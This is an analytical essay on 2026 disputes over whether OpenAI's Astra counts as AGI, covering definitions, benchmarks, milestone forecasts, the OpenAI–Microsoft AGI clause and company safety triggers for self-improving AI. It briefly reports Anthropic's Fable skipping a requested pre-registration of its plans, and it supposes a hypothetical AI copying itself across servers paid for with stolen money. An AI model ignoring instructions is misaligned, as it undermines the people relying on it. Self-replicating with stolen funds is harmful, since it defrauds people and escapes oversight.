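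OpenAI did not formally declare that Astra was AGI, and its launch page doesn't call the model AGI, according to Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to an earlier agreement with Microsoft. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account from The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently described AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

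Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September and added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company built the OpenAI campus in Abilene, Texas, and who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI" (The Next Web, 2026). Both men had a commercial interest in the claim. According to TechSpot, Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. If he was right then, Astra did not bring about AGI in September.

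### The replies

ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, though it called the model a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in ARC Prize's standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. Astra fell short of that requirement, regardless of how well it did with OpenAI's own memory features.

In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, was confident that someone would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He added that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the magazine that she didn't believe Astra had achieved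 AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it against. The lack of a stable definition is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim as unproven, but not to conclude that it is false, because without one nobody can show that Astra falls short of AGI either.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, complained that Huang had given no evidence or definition. He described the post as an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". His own standard was a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They had proposed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality, and Marcus thought Astra might complete one or two.

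Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agrees with Marcus that Huang's post was closer to marketing than measurement, but reaches the opposite verdict on Astra. It objects that Marcus helped develop the Hendrycks definition and then switched to the ten tasks, several of which seem to Forrester more like superintelligence than AGI. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* makes the milder point that the ten tasks are a proposal, not an accepted standard.

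### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, tried to replace the argument with a comparison. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published on 10 September, observes that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It also accepts that researchers have no generally agreed test to offer instead. It therefore sets Astra's results beside many of the tests that researchers have proposed over the years:

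- **Turing's imitation game.** The entry is "Prior GPT evidence", meaning results from OpenAI's earlier models.
- **The Lovelace Test**, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't account for through its design. The entry is again "Prior GPT evidence".
- **Learning in unfamiliar environments.** Astra has direct results here, and the report gives both of its ARC-AGI-3 scores.
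- **Mathematics.** OpenAI reports 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.
- **Computer and professional work.** OpenAI reports 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, 59.3 percent on the office tasks of Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests whether it can automate a workflow with several steps.

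According to the report, nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. It reviews several tests that have little to do with using a computer, such as Wozniak's coffee test and Nilsson's employment test.

Results from earlier models are weaker evidence than tests of Astra itself. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version of Turing's game, and Astra could probably hold a conversation at least as well, but that is an inference from GPT-4.5's result.

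The AGI Society warns against a similar mistake with the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution within days of the AGI claims. By OpenAI's account, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then helped put it into a form a computer could check. Even if the proof is correct, Astra should not be credited with finding it. Someone who says that "OpenAI has AGI" may have several systems in mind, while the definitions of Morris and colleagues and of Hendrycks and colleagues apply to one system at a time.

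### Astra on six definitions

| Definition | Evidence on Astra | Verdict | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Better than its predecessor at operating computers and automating workflows; mixed results on workplace tasks | Not shown | A comparison with workers across most kinds of paid work |
| DeepMind levels: matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks (Competent AGI) | Very high scores in mathematics and on unfamiliar games | Possible but unproven | An agreed list of tasks, with skilled adults' results on each |
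| Hendrycks profile: full marks on ten abilities | The published totals, 27% and 57%, belong to GPT-4 and GPT-5 | None possible from those totals | Marks for Astra on all ten abilities, especially long-term memory storage |
| Learning efficiency: learns whatever people can, as efficiently | Beat the human baseline for actions on 96% of game levels with OpenAI's memory features; scored 62.7% without them | Met for short games in one setup; not shown in general | Learning on open-ended problems, and memory of it days later |
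| Rate of progress: the field is advancing at a set speed | Large gains over the previous model on some tests and none on others | Doesn't apply to a single model | A speed that would count as AGI, and a scale for measuring it |
| Self-sustaining loop: AI keeps up the pace of its own improvement | Earlier models helped to supervise Astra's training | Not shown | How much AI sped up the research, and whether progress would continue without more people and chips |

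Business Standard points out that Astra's clearest gains are in the autonomy that the Charter requires. OpenAI estimates that Astra succeeds more often on OSWorld tasks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and takes about 40 minutes for a typical task, compared with 75 for Sol. But Astra's score of 59.3 percent on professional tasks doesn't show whether it outperforms people, who would fail some of those tasks too.

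Independent results were also less favourable than OpenAI's. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra below Sol on a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Two sets of tests meant to represent real work therefore gave conflicting results on whether Astra was an improvement.

People tend to change the Charter's wording when they repeat it. Fortune's summary requires AGI to do "all" economically valuable work "as well as or better than humans", whereas the Charter requires it to "outperform" humans at "most" such work. A system that couldn't fix a leaking pipe would fail Fortune's version, however good it was at everything else. OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asks which humans this means, at which tasks, and with what tools.

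Of the capability thresholds, Astra probably comes closest to Competent AGI on the DeepMind scale. That level would allow many of the gaps that Walsh expects to find. ARC Prize's human comparison can't settle whether Astra reaches it, because ARC Prize didn't select its players for skill at puzzles and the games are only one kind of task. Forrester's phrase "barely competent" is based on the firm's own criteria, not the DeepMind scale.

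The Hendrycks definition is much harder to meet. If Astra, like GPT-5, doesn't store new long-term memories, it isn't AGI by this definition. Its ARC-AGI-3 scores are no evidence that it does.

OpenAI's rate of progress between two consecutive models, Sol and Astra, looks very fast, modest or non-existent, depending on the test. Goldstuck reports that the AutomationBench score more than doubled, from 18.1 percent for Sol to 41.4 percent for Astra, while the score on Agents' Last Exam rose from 53.6 to 59.3. At launch, both models scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests.

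The evidence for a loop is mostly a remark at the launch that earlier models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. Siegler thinks this could matter far more than any declaration of AGI if the role keeps growing. But OpenAI didn't quantify "significant", and supervising training is only one part of making a model. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the loop's strength using a survey conducted at Anthropic before Astra's release, so their estimate can't show what Astra contributed to OpenAI's research.

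### "Jagged AGI" in November

Two months later, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, asked whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which he had tried before its release, was AGI. He defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He acknowledged that this leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most jobs, where using a computer is only one of many tasks. His answer was "almost", or what he calls "Jagged AGI".

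Mollick gave Fable large, open-ended projects. In one, he asked it to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights and the knob, and wrote six playable games on its first attempt.

In another project, Fable chose a question in entrepreneurship research, found the data and wrote a paper. It estimated that new company registrations rose by about 17 percent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about the same proportion when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick admired the research design and thought the paper was close to a real contribution. But the paper was 182 pages long, because Fable added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked Fable to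 register its plans publicly in advance, but it didn't, and it wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

Mollick found other, similar weaknesses. He asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and it produced first an accurate but joyless website and then a children's game. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of a complaint, but had noticed none of them itself. Mollick also asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year, and Fable produced a plan that would have impressed him if it had come from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before Fable could try to run the business, and wrote that if AGI means running one independently, "we are likely not there yet".

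These are one person's informal trials, and no human experts did the same projects for comparison. Mollick is well placed to judge a business plan or an entrepreneurship paper, but nobody, including him, had fully checked the paper's results. Someone who uses the Charter's definition instead of his can still use his observations to conclude that Fable is further from AGI than "almost", because most of the jobs he excluded would count.

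### What more testing could settle

One way to sort these disagreements is to ask which would remain if everyone had the same complete set of test results.

Walsh's prediction about the eight-year-old and Marcus's estimate that Astra could do one or two of his ten tasks are both factual claims, although marking the tasks would take some judgment. Whether Astra outperforms most workers is also a factual question, but answering it would take a lot of resources.

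Live Science reports that an early draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra 98.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, while the published version gave 99.9, and that two Stanford researchers saw the changing figures as a sign of repeated testing in search of the best score. ARC Prize's results include both scores, at different reasoning settings. OpenAI may have picked the higher one, but the choice made little difference. The researchers also noticed that OpenAI changed Astra's published rate of false statements from 4.2 to 2.0 percent and then changed it back, which ARC Prize's results don't explain.

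The argument over the scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent is mostly about what "AGI" means. ARC Prize measured both scores, and the remaining question is whether a system that needs its maker's memory features to solve the games can still be AGI. Forrester and Marcus might also agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is enough for AGI.

Marcus and Brundage set their threshold of eight tasks out of ten before Astra existed, so a future model could prove Marcus wrong by reaching it. Brockman and Huang named no result that would have changed their minds. Brockman's claim would be especially hard to refute, because if Astra didn't qualify, the next model still might.

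## In what order might the milestones arrive, and when?

A system could meet one definition of AGI but not others, and some of the milestones people call AGI could arrive years apart. Several forecasters have therefore stopped giving a single date for AGI and now give dates for narrower milestones.

### Narrower milestones

Hendrycks and colleagues reserve "AGI" for AI that gets full marks on their ten abilities, and they name other kinds of AI that might come before or after it. "Recursive AI" could do all of AI research and development alone and produce markedly better systems. "Self-sustaining AI" could keep itself running indefinitely. "Replacement AI" would do almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, which would make human labour economically obsolete.

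An AI could reach some of these milestones without passing the AGI test. A program that copied itself between rented servers and paid for them with stolen money might keep running for years even if it couldn't follow the plot of a film. Hendrycks and colleagues don't predict when any of the milestones will arrive, though in October 2025 they thought a perfect AGI score was unlikely within a year.

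In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines her milestones by what would happen to a field if all its human workers stopped. A field reaches adequacy when AI can make some progress without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would speed up progress.

Farming hasn't even reached adequacy. Without tractors and harvesters, yields might fall by more than 90 percent, but without farmers they would fall by 100 percent. These losses can add up to more than 100 percent because people and machines depend on each other. A laboratory whose progress would fall by 80 percent without AI and by 60 percent without people would be past parity, even though its people still did important work.

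Cotra applies this scale to both AI research and AI production, which includes chip factories and power stations, giving six milestones. In early 2026 she thought AI was close to adequacy at AI research and might already have reached it. People might not notice, because no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it.

Cotra's self-sufficient AI population, which could outlive humanity, is a production milestone, so it depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If people still ran the power stations, AI that was capable of running them might not survive without us. Cotra argued in Planned Obsolescence that this dependence is a useful feature of the milestone, because she expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to. Anyone who expects a longer delay disagrees with her forecast and not only with her terminology.

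She considers self-sufficiency a late milestone. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she suggested weaker versions based on how many people a population of AIs would need to keep going, and whether those people would need expertise or could just follow the AIs' instructions.

The first milestone in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is the "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is roughly Cotra's parity, applied only to coding. The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, also needs research taste. The group uses "AGI" to mean a later milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

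In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, readers objected that no company will ever face the choice that the coder definition describes, so people could disagree about whether AI had reached the milestone with no way to settle it. One reader suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll instead, which an accountant could check. The project accepted that its definition had weaknesses but said the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse.

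### Breadth first or the loop first

One view is that AI will reach human-level breadth first and then start to improve itself. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion follows this order. Genewein and colleagues also start from human-level AGI and describe four routes from there to superintelligence: recursive improvement, larger scale, new methods, and large groups of AI systems working together. But they also think a partial loop of self-improvement is plausibly running already, because AI helps create training data for its successors.

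This order is most likely if AI research needs nearly everything a general mind can do. A researcher has to remember months of failed experiments, tell a discovery from a bug, and decide which project should get the chips. If AI can't do research without these abilities, the first system to close the loop will already be close to passing many tests for AGI.

Alternatively, AI could become very good at research while still poor at much else, and its research could then produce the missing abilities. The AI Futures Project's model follows this order: coding is automated before research taste, and progress then accelerates rapidly. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the group's forecasts, told 80,000 Hours that the AI companies' plan is also "to automate the AI research first so they can go faster". Cotra expects automated research to produce AI that learns new skills from far less data than today's systems,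 including the skills to operate robots and make chips. Karnofsky's PASTA, which could automate science while being bad at other work, would also fit this order.

The loop-first order assumes that AI research depends on a limited set of abilities that AI can acquire early, and that the resulting discoveries help with other kinds of work. If only the first assumption is true, the result could be the Builder, which designs better and better AI researchers that never learn other tasks, such as planning a holiday.

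AI research takes more than one skill. Epoch AI divides the work of a leading AI company into over sixty tasks in six categories and rates how far current AI automates each one. A company could automate most of these tasks and still have to wait for people to do the rest.

The best evidence on which tasks will be automated last comes from people who have tried to hand whole projects to AI. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes giving AI agents two software engineering (SWE) projects that would each take a person three to thirty years. He estimates that the agents did three to twelve months of useful work. An agent can write tests for its own code and keep fixing the code until it passes, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project.

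The agents did much worse when Greenblatt asked them to improve a piece of AI research that people had already optimised. They made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to slightly over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, and were bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them. These are one person's estimates, and he doesn't identify the projects, so nobody else can check them. But the pattern fits the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI that AI is better at carrying out research than at directing it.

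Research taste might not hold AI back for long. In the spring, Greenblatt thought AI was at least several years from matching the best human experts at it. By August, the AI Futures Project was citing preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on a test of research taste. The test used tasks with checkable answers, where AI tends to do best, so the result may not carry over to choosing a research programme.

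AI may also speed up research considerably before it has good research taste. Greenblatt believes much of today's progress comes from fairly unexciting work, and that very fast engineers with mediocre taste could do a lot of it if people supplied the ideas. If he is right, the improvement loop will become much stronger while people are still part of it and before AI has human-level breadth. This seems more likely than either order in its simple form.

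Which milestone comes first also depends on what counts as AGI. If the forgetful Graduate can pass the test, AGI could arrive years before a closed loop. Adding physical work to the test, or Hendrycks's requirement for long-term memory, makes the loop more likely to come first.

### The dates beside the definitions

Forecasts of "AGI" range from 2028 to the middle of the century. The table lists each date next to what the forecaster was asked about, along with forecasts of related milestones.

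Three of the forecasts come from large groups. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, has two questions about general AI, and the forecast dates below are as of July. Sarma and colleagues report the results of a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts.

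In October, Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. By AGI he means AI that matches people in every mental ability. He chairs Google DeepMind, having given up its daily running in August to become chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
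| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | An automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes four tests, including a typed Turing test and a school mathematics exam | August 2028 |
| Hassabis | The full cognitive range of the human brain | 2028 or 2029 |
| Cotra | Parity in AI research | Early 2030 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | An automated coder | Mid-2030 |
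| Greenblatt | Parity in AI research | Early 2031 |
| Cotra | Parity in AI production | Mid-2032 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system that passes a harder Turing test and other exams, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI production and in winning wars | Late 2034 |
| Cotra | A self-sufficient AI population | More likely than not by early 2036 |
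| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Most of these dates are medians, so the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to arrive after the date as before it. The institute's 2050 date instead assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical expert considered 80 percent likely. Without that assumption, the date at which AGI becomes more likely than not would be later than 2050.

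The AI Futures dates are from April. In August, the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier and specified that they assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, whereas a Metaculus forecaster has to allow for the chance that governments slow AI down. The group's November forecast, whose title puts the intelligence explosion in 2027, suggests that it has since moved its dates earlier again.

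Hassabis has also brought his forecast forward quickly. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035. In April he still listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems. He has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public pay attention, so his dates call for some caution.

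### How much do the definitions matter?

Comparing the same people's answers to different questions helps isolate the effect of a definition. Cotra says that when powerful AI seems only a few years away, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Metaculus forecasts from July 2026 support her, with "weakly general AI" about two years away and the "first general AI system" about six, although the two questions attract similar numbers of forecasters. Cotra's median is about two and a half years later for production than for research.

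The gap in the AI Impacts survey is much larger, at 69 years. Sarma and colleagues say full automation of labour also requires economic deployment, but it's hard to see why that would take seven decades once machines were better at every task. Some of the gap probably comes from question wording, which Sarma and colleagues report can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

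A small change in the definition can make little difference to the forecast. Greenblatt gave a 30 percent chance that AI research would reach parity by the end of 2028. He gave about 26 percent for full automation, which he defined as the point at which firing everyone would slow progress by only about 5 percent. He evidently thinks that if AI reaches parity by then, full automation will probably follow soon afterwards. Someone who expected the last few research tasks to take ten more years to automate would give a much lower figure for full automation.

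Definitions can't explain the widest disagreement in the table. With Kokotajlo's April settings, the AI Futures model put superintelligence in mid-2029, about a year after the automated coder. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put a much less demanding milestone in 2050, so the gap of more than twenty years would be even wider if both forecasts were for the same milestone. Hassabis also combines an early date with a high standard. His test of what he expects from AI is whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1901 could make Einstein's discoveries of 1905, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026).

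Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude from their review that definitions account for much of the apparent disagreement. But people with similar training in the same organisations, looking at the same data, still often give very different dates.

### When forecasters answer the same question

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland use the same model and definition of an automated coder, but their April medians were two years apart. Lifland explained why to a reader of the AI Futures Project by changing Kokotajlo's settings one at a time. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model gave June 2028. Raising the current doubling time of METR's time horizon from 4 to 4.5 months moved the date to October 2028.

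Lifland then changed the time horizon that an automated coder would need at an 80 percent success rate from Kokotajlo's median of one year of human work to his own median of 125 years. This moved the date to December 2029, almost exactly the date he got with his own settings. His final forecast was a few months later because he also allowed for things the model leaves out.

So most of the difference came from the required horizon, which is partly a matter of definition. Lifland thinks an automated coder needs a higher level of reliability than Kokotajlo thinks it needs, and they count the hours differently for tasks that many people would normally share. Both accept the sentence about laying off the engineers but disagree about which measurable level of ability it implies.

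By August, the AI Futures Project had found time horizons too uncertain a guide and preferred to use coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. In the simplest version of the method, the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. The time left is

doubling time × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is the present uplift and U is the uplift an automated coder would provide. Kokotajlo's estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which gives 21 months, or roughly May 2028. The results of changing one estimate at a time are:

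| Change | Months left | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |

Over these ranges, uncertainty about how much AI helps now matters more than uncertainty about the threshold for AGI. The 1.2 figure is the top of the range METR found in a study of programmers. METR thought its estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff survey gave 4, which is probably too high. Better measurements of how much AI helps now would therefore help narrow the forecasts, even if nobody agreed on a definition of AGI.

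The project also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is encouraging, but the same few people chose the settings for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its estimated chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 percent to 60.

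Subtracting one median from another also gives a poor estimate of the time between two milestones. Suppose the first milestone will take one, two or nine years, with equal chances, and the second will independently take one, two or nine years more, with the same chances. The median is two years for the first milestone and ten for the second, which suggests an eight-year gap, but the median gap is two years. A nine-year delay in either step pushes back the second milestone, but only a delay in the second step lengthens the gap.

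Greenblatt's forecasts show the same effect. His median dates for parity in AI research and for top-expert-dominating AI are about three and a half years apart, but if parity comes before 2035, he expects the step from the first to the second to take only about 1.75 years. A government that based its plans on the gap between the medians would expect about twice as much time as he does in that case.

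## What depends on the definition in contracts and safety rules?

For nearly seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft gave the arrival of AGI commercial consequences. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and supplied computing power in return for access to its technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI licensed only what it called "pre-AGI technologies". The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition of AGI, which matches the one in OpenAI's Charter almost word for word.

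### Who gets to declare AGI?

At first, OpenAI's nonprofit board was to decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover the resulting system, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI*. OpenAI's for-profit arm had a legal duty to pursue the nonprofit's mission, and the clause prevented a commercial partner from controlling AGI. But it also gave OpenAI a way to end or renegotiate Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would use a high-performing model to declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

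A 2023 agreement made it harder to declare AGI early. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, or about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this requirement as an addition to the Charter's definition, so a very profitable but narrow program wouldn't have qualified. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

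The profit test is still a capability threshold, but it depends on the market as well as the system. A company that owned the world's only AGI might make $100 billion in profit from it, but if five companies had identical systems, competition might prevent any of them from making that much. The test also required only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI could have claimed to pass before earning the money. OpenAI and Microsoft could then have argued over a sales forecast instead of a definition of intelligence.

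In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The table compares the terms announced then (OpenAI, 2025) with those announced the following April (OpenAI, 2026).

| Microsoft's right | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to OpenAI's models and products | Until 2032, including models made after AGI, but exclusive only until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
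| Access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Sale of OpenAI's models to software developers | Only through Microsoft's Azure cloud until AGI | Through any cloud provider |
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

OpenAI could no longer decide alone, but the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI. The experts could therefore reject a premature declaration but couldn't force OpenAI to make one it was delaying. OpenAI's announcement didn't name the experts or the test they would use.

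At a hypothetical $6 billion a year in revenue payments, OpenAI would have saved $18 billion if the panel had verified AGI three years before the payments would otherwise have ended. It would have saved that much even if its products were the same before and after the decision.

Microsoft stood to lose its share of revenue, but it also owned about 27 percent of OpenAI. That stake, worth roughly $135 billion, might have risen in value if investors believed that OpenAI had built AGI. A company in that position could benefit from telling investors that AGI was close and the panel that it was far away.

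The April 2026 terms avoid this problem because OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and TechYes both conclude from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies. Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September, but no payment depended on whether he was right. Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* reports the size of the cap on these payments, which Reuters couldn't verify.

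The new terms rely on dates and sums of money, which are much easier to check than AGI, so they are better for working out what is owed. But they don't serve the original clause's purpose, which was to protect the nonprofit by keeping AGI out of Microsoft's licence. If OpenAI built AGI in 2028, Microsoft would have a licence to use it. The nonprofit had lost that protection before the clause was removed, because the October 2025 agreement extended the licence to models made after AGI.

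### What triggers the safety policies?

AI companies also have safety policies that require extra precautions when AI reaches a certain point. The danger depends on what AI can do and how quickly it is changing, not on the date, so the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use triggers based on the automation of AI research. These triggers don't require anyone to decide whether a system is AGI.

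The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two such triggers. The first is met if Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. This is a capability threshold. A model that met it could close the improvement loop, at least for the work these employees do, but the loop might still slow down.

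The second trigger is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI's overall capabilities.
- The automation of research or engineering is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

The first part is a rate and the other two concern a loop. The rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. If Anthropic expected 12 index points a year and the fastest earlier period had averaged 15, progress would have to reach 30 points a year, twice the higher figure.

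Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would mean two ninefold increases in one year, or 81-fold growth. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient. That is three threefold improvements instead of one, so software progress would have to be three times as fast. With the λ of 0.6 used earlier for duplicated research, this would take about six times as much research effort.

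In the February 2026 version of the rule, Anthropic wrote of compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress or productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress. A laboratory whose researchers became twice as productive would have met the productivity reading of the rule but fallen well short of the progress reading.

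OpenAI's rules come from its *Preparedness Framework*, which it last revised in April 2025. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach. The framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

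For AI self-improvement, a model reaches High if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". It reaches Critical if it meets either a capability threshold, by being "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a rate of improvement, by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeping this up for several months. OpenAI gives both as signs of fully automated research, but meeting either one would not show whether the pace would last without more chips.

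The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar pair of levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use in AI development leads to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", so this level depends on a rate of improvement and its cause. A model reaches the automation level, which is a capability threshold, if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost.

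| Company | Trigger | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers | Threshold |
| Anthropic | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further | Rate and loop |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as a mid-career assistant for every researcher | Threshold |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI is a superhuman research scientist | Threshold |
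| OpenAI, Critical | Progress is five times as fast for several months | Rate |
| Google DeepMind | AI use substantially accelerates progress | Rate, with AI as the cause |
| Google DeepMind | AI could replace any team working on AI | Threshold |

Anthropic's acceleration trigger comes closest to describing a self-sustaining loop, because it depends on what would happen next. But it doesn't require Anthropic to show that progress would continue with fixed supplies of people, chips and money.

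### How late can an alarm sound?

The online critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI's fivefold trigger comes too late, because by the time it has been met for several months, the laboratory could have made about three years of progress at the old pace. This is roughly right if "several" means seven months, which at five times the old pace would produce 35 months of progress, but three months would produce only 15.

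The gap between OpenAI's rule and Anthropic's twofold trigger could be larger, because progress would probably keep speeding up between the two. Suppose a laboratory's pace of progress doubles every six months. It would reach Anthropic's trigger after six months and five times its original pace after about fourteen. If OpenAI's rule then required three more months, it would take effect about eleven months after Anthropic's trigger. In those eleven months, the laboratory would make more progress than it would have made in three and a half years at its original pace.

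However, OpenAI can also declare a model Critical because it is a superhuman research scientist, without waiting for the acceleration. This might happen much earlier, but only if OpenAI could recognise such a system, and the evidence on research taste shows how hard that could be to test.

The critique also objects that the rule doesn't define a generation of models or specify how many months "several" means. The critique proposes that companies stop when an independent body finds that METR's 50 percent time horizon has passed two months. This threshold would be clearer, but METR couldn't measure it with the tasks it had in the spring. Two months of full-time work is about 340 hours, roughly 20 times the 16 hours above which METR called its estimates unreliable.

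### Can outsiders check the triggers?

A capability threshold is usually easier to audit than a rate of improvement or a self-sustaining loop. Someone with access to a model can give it a task, record the result and let another examiner repeat the test. To check a rate of improvement, an auditor needs comparable results from several generations of models, including ones the company hasn't released. To check a loop, the auditor also has to separate AI's contribution from that of extra people and chips. Only the company has access to most of the records needed for these last two checks.

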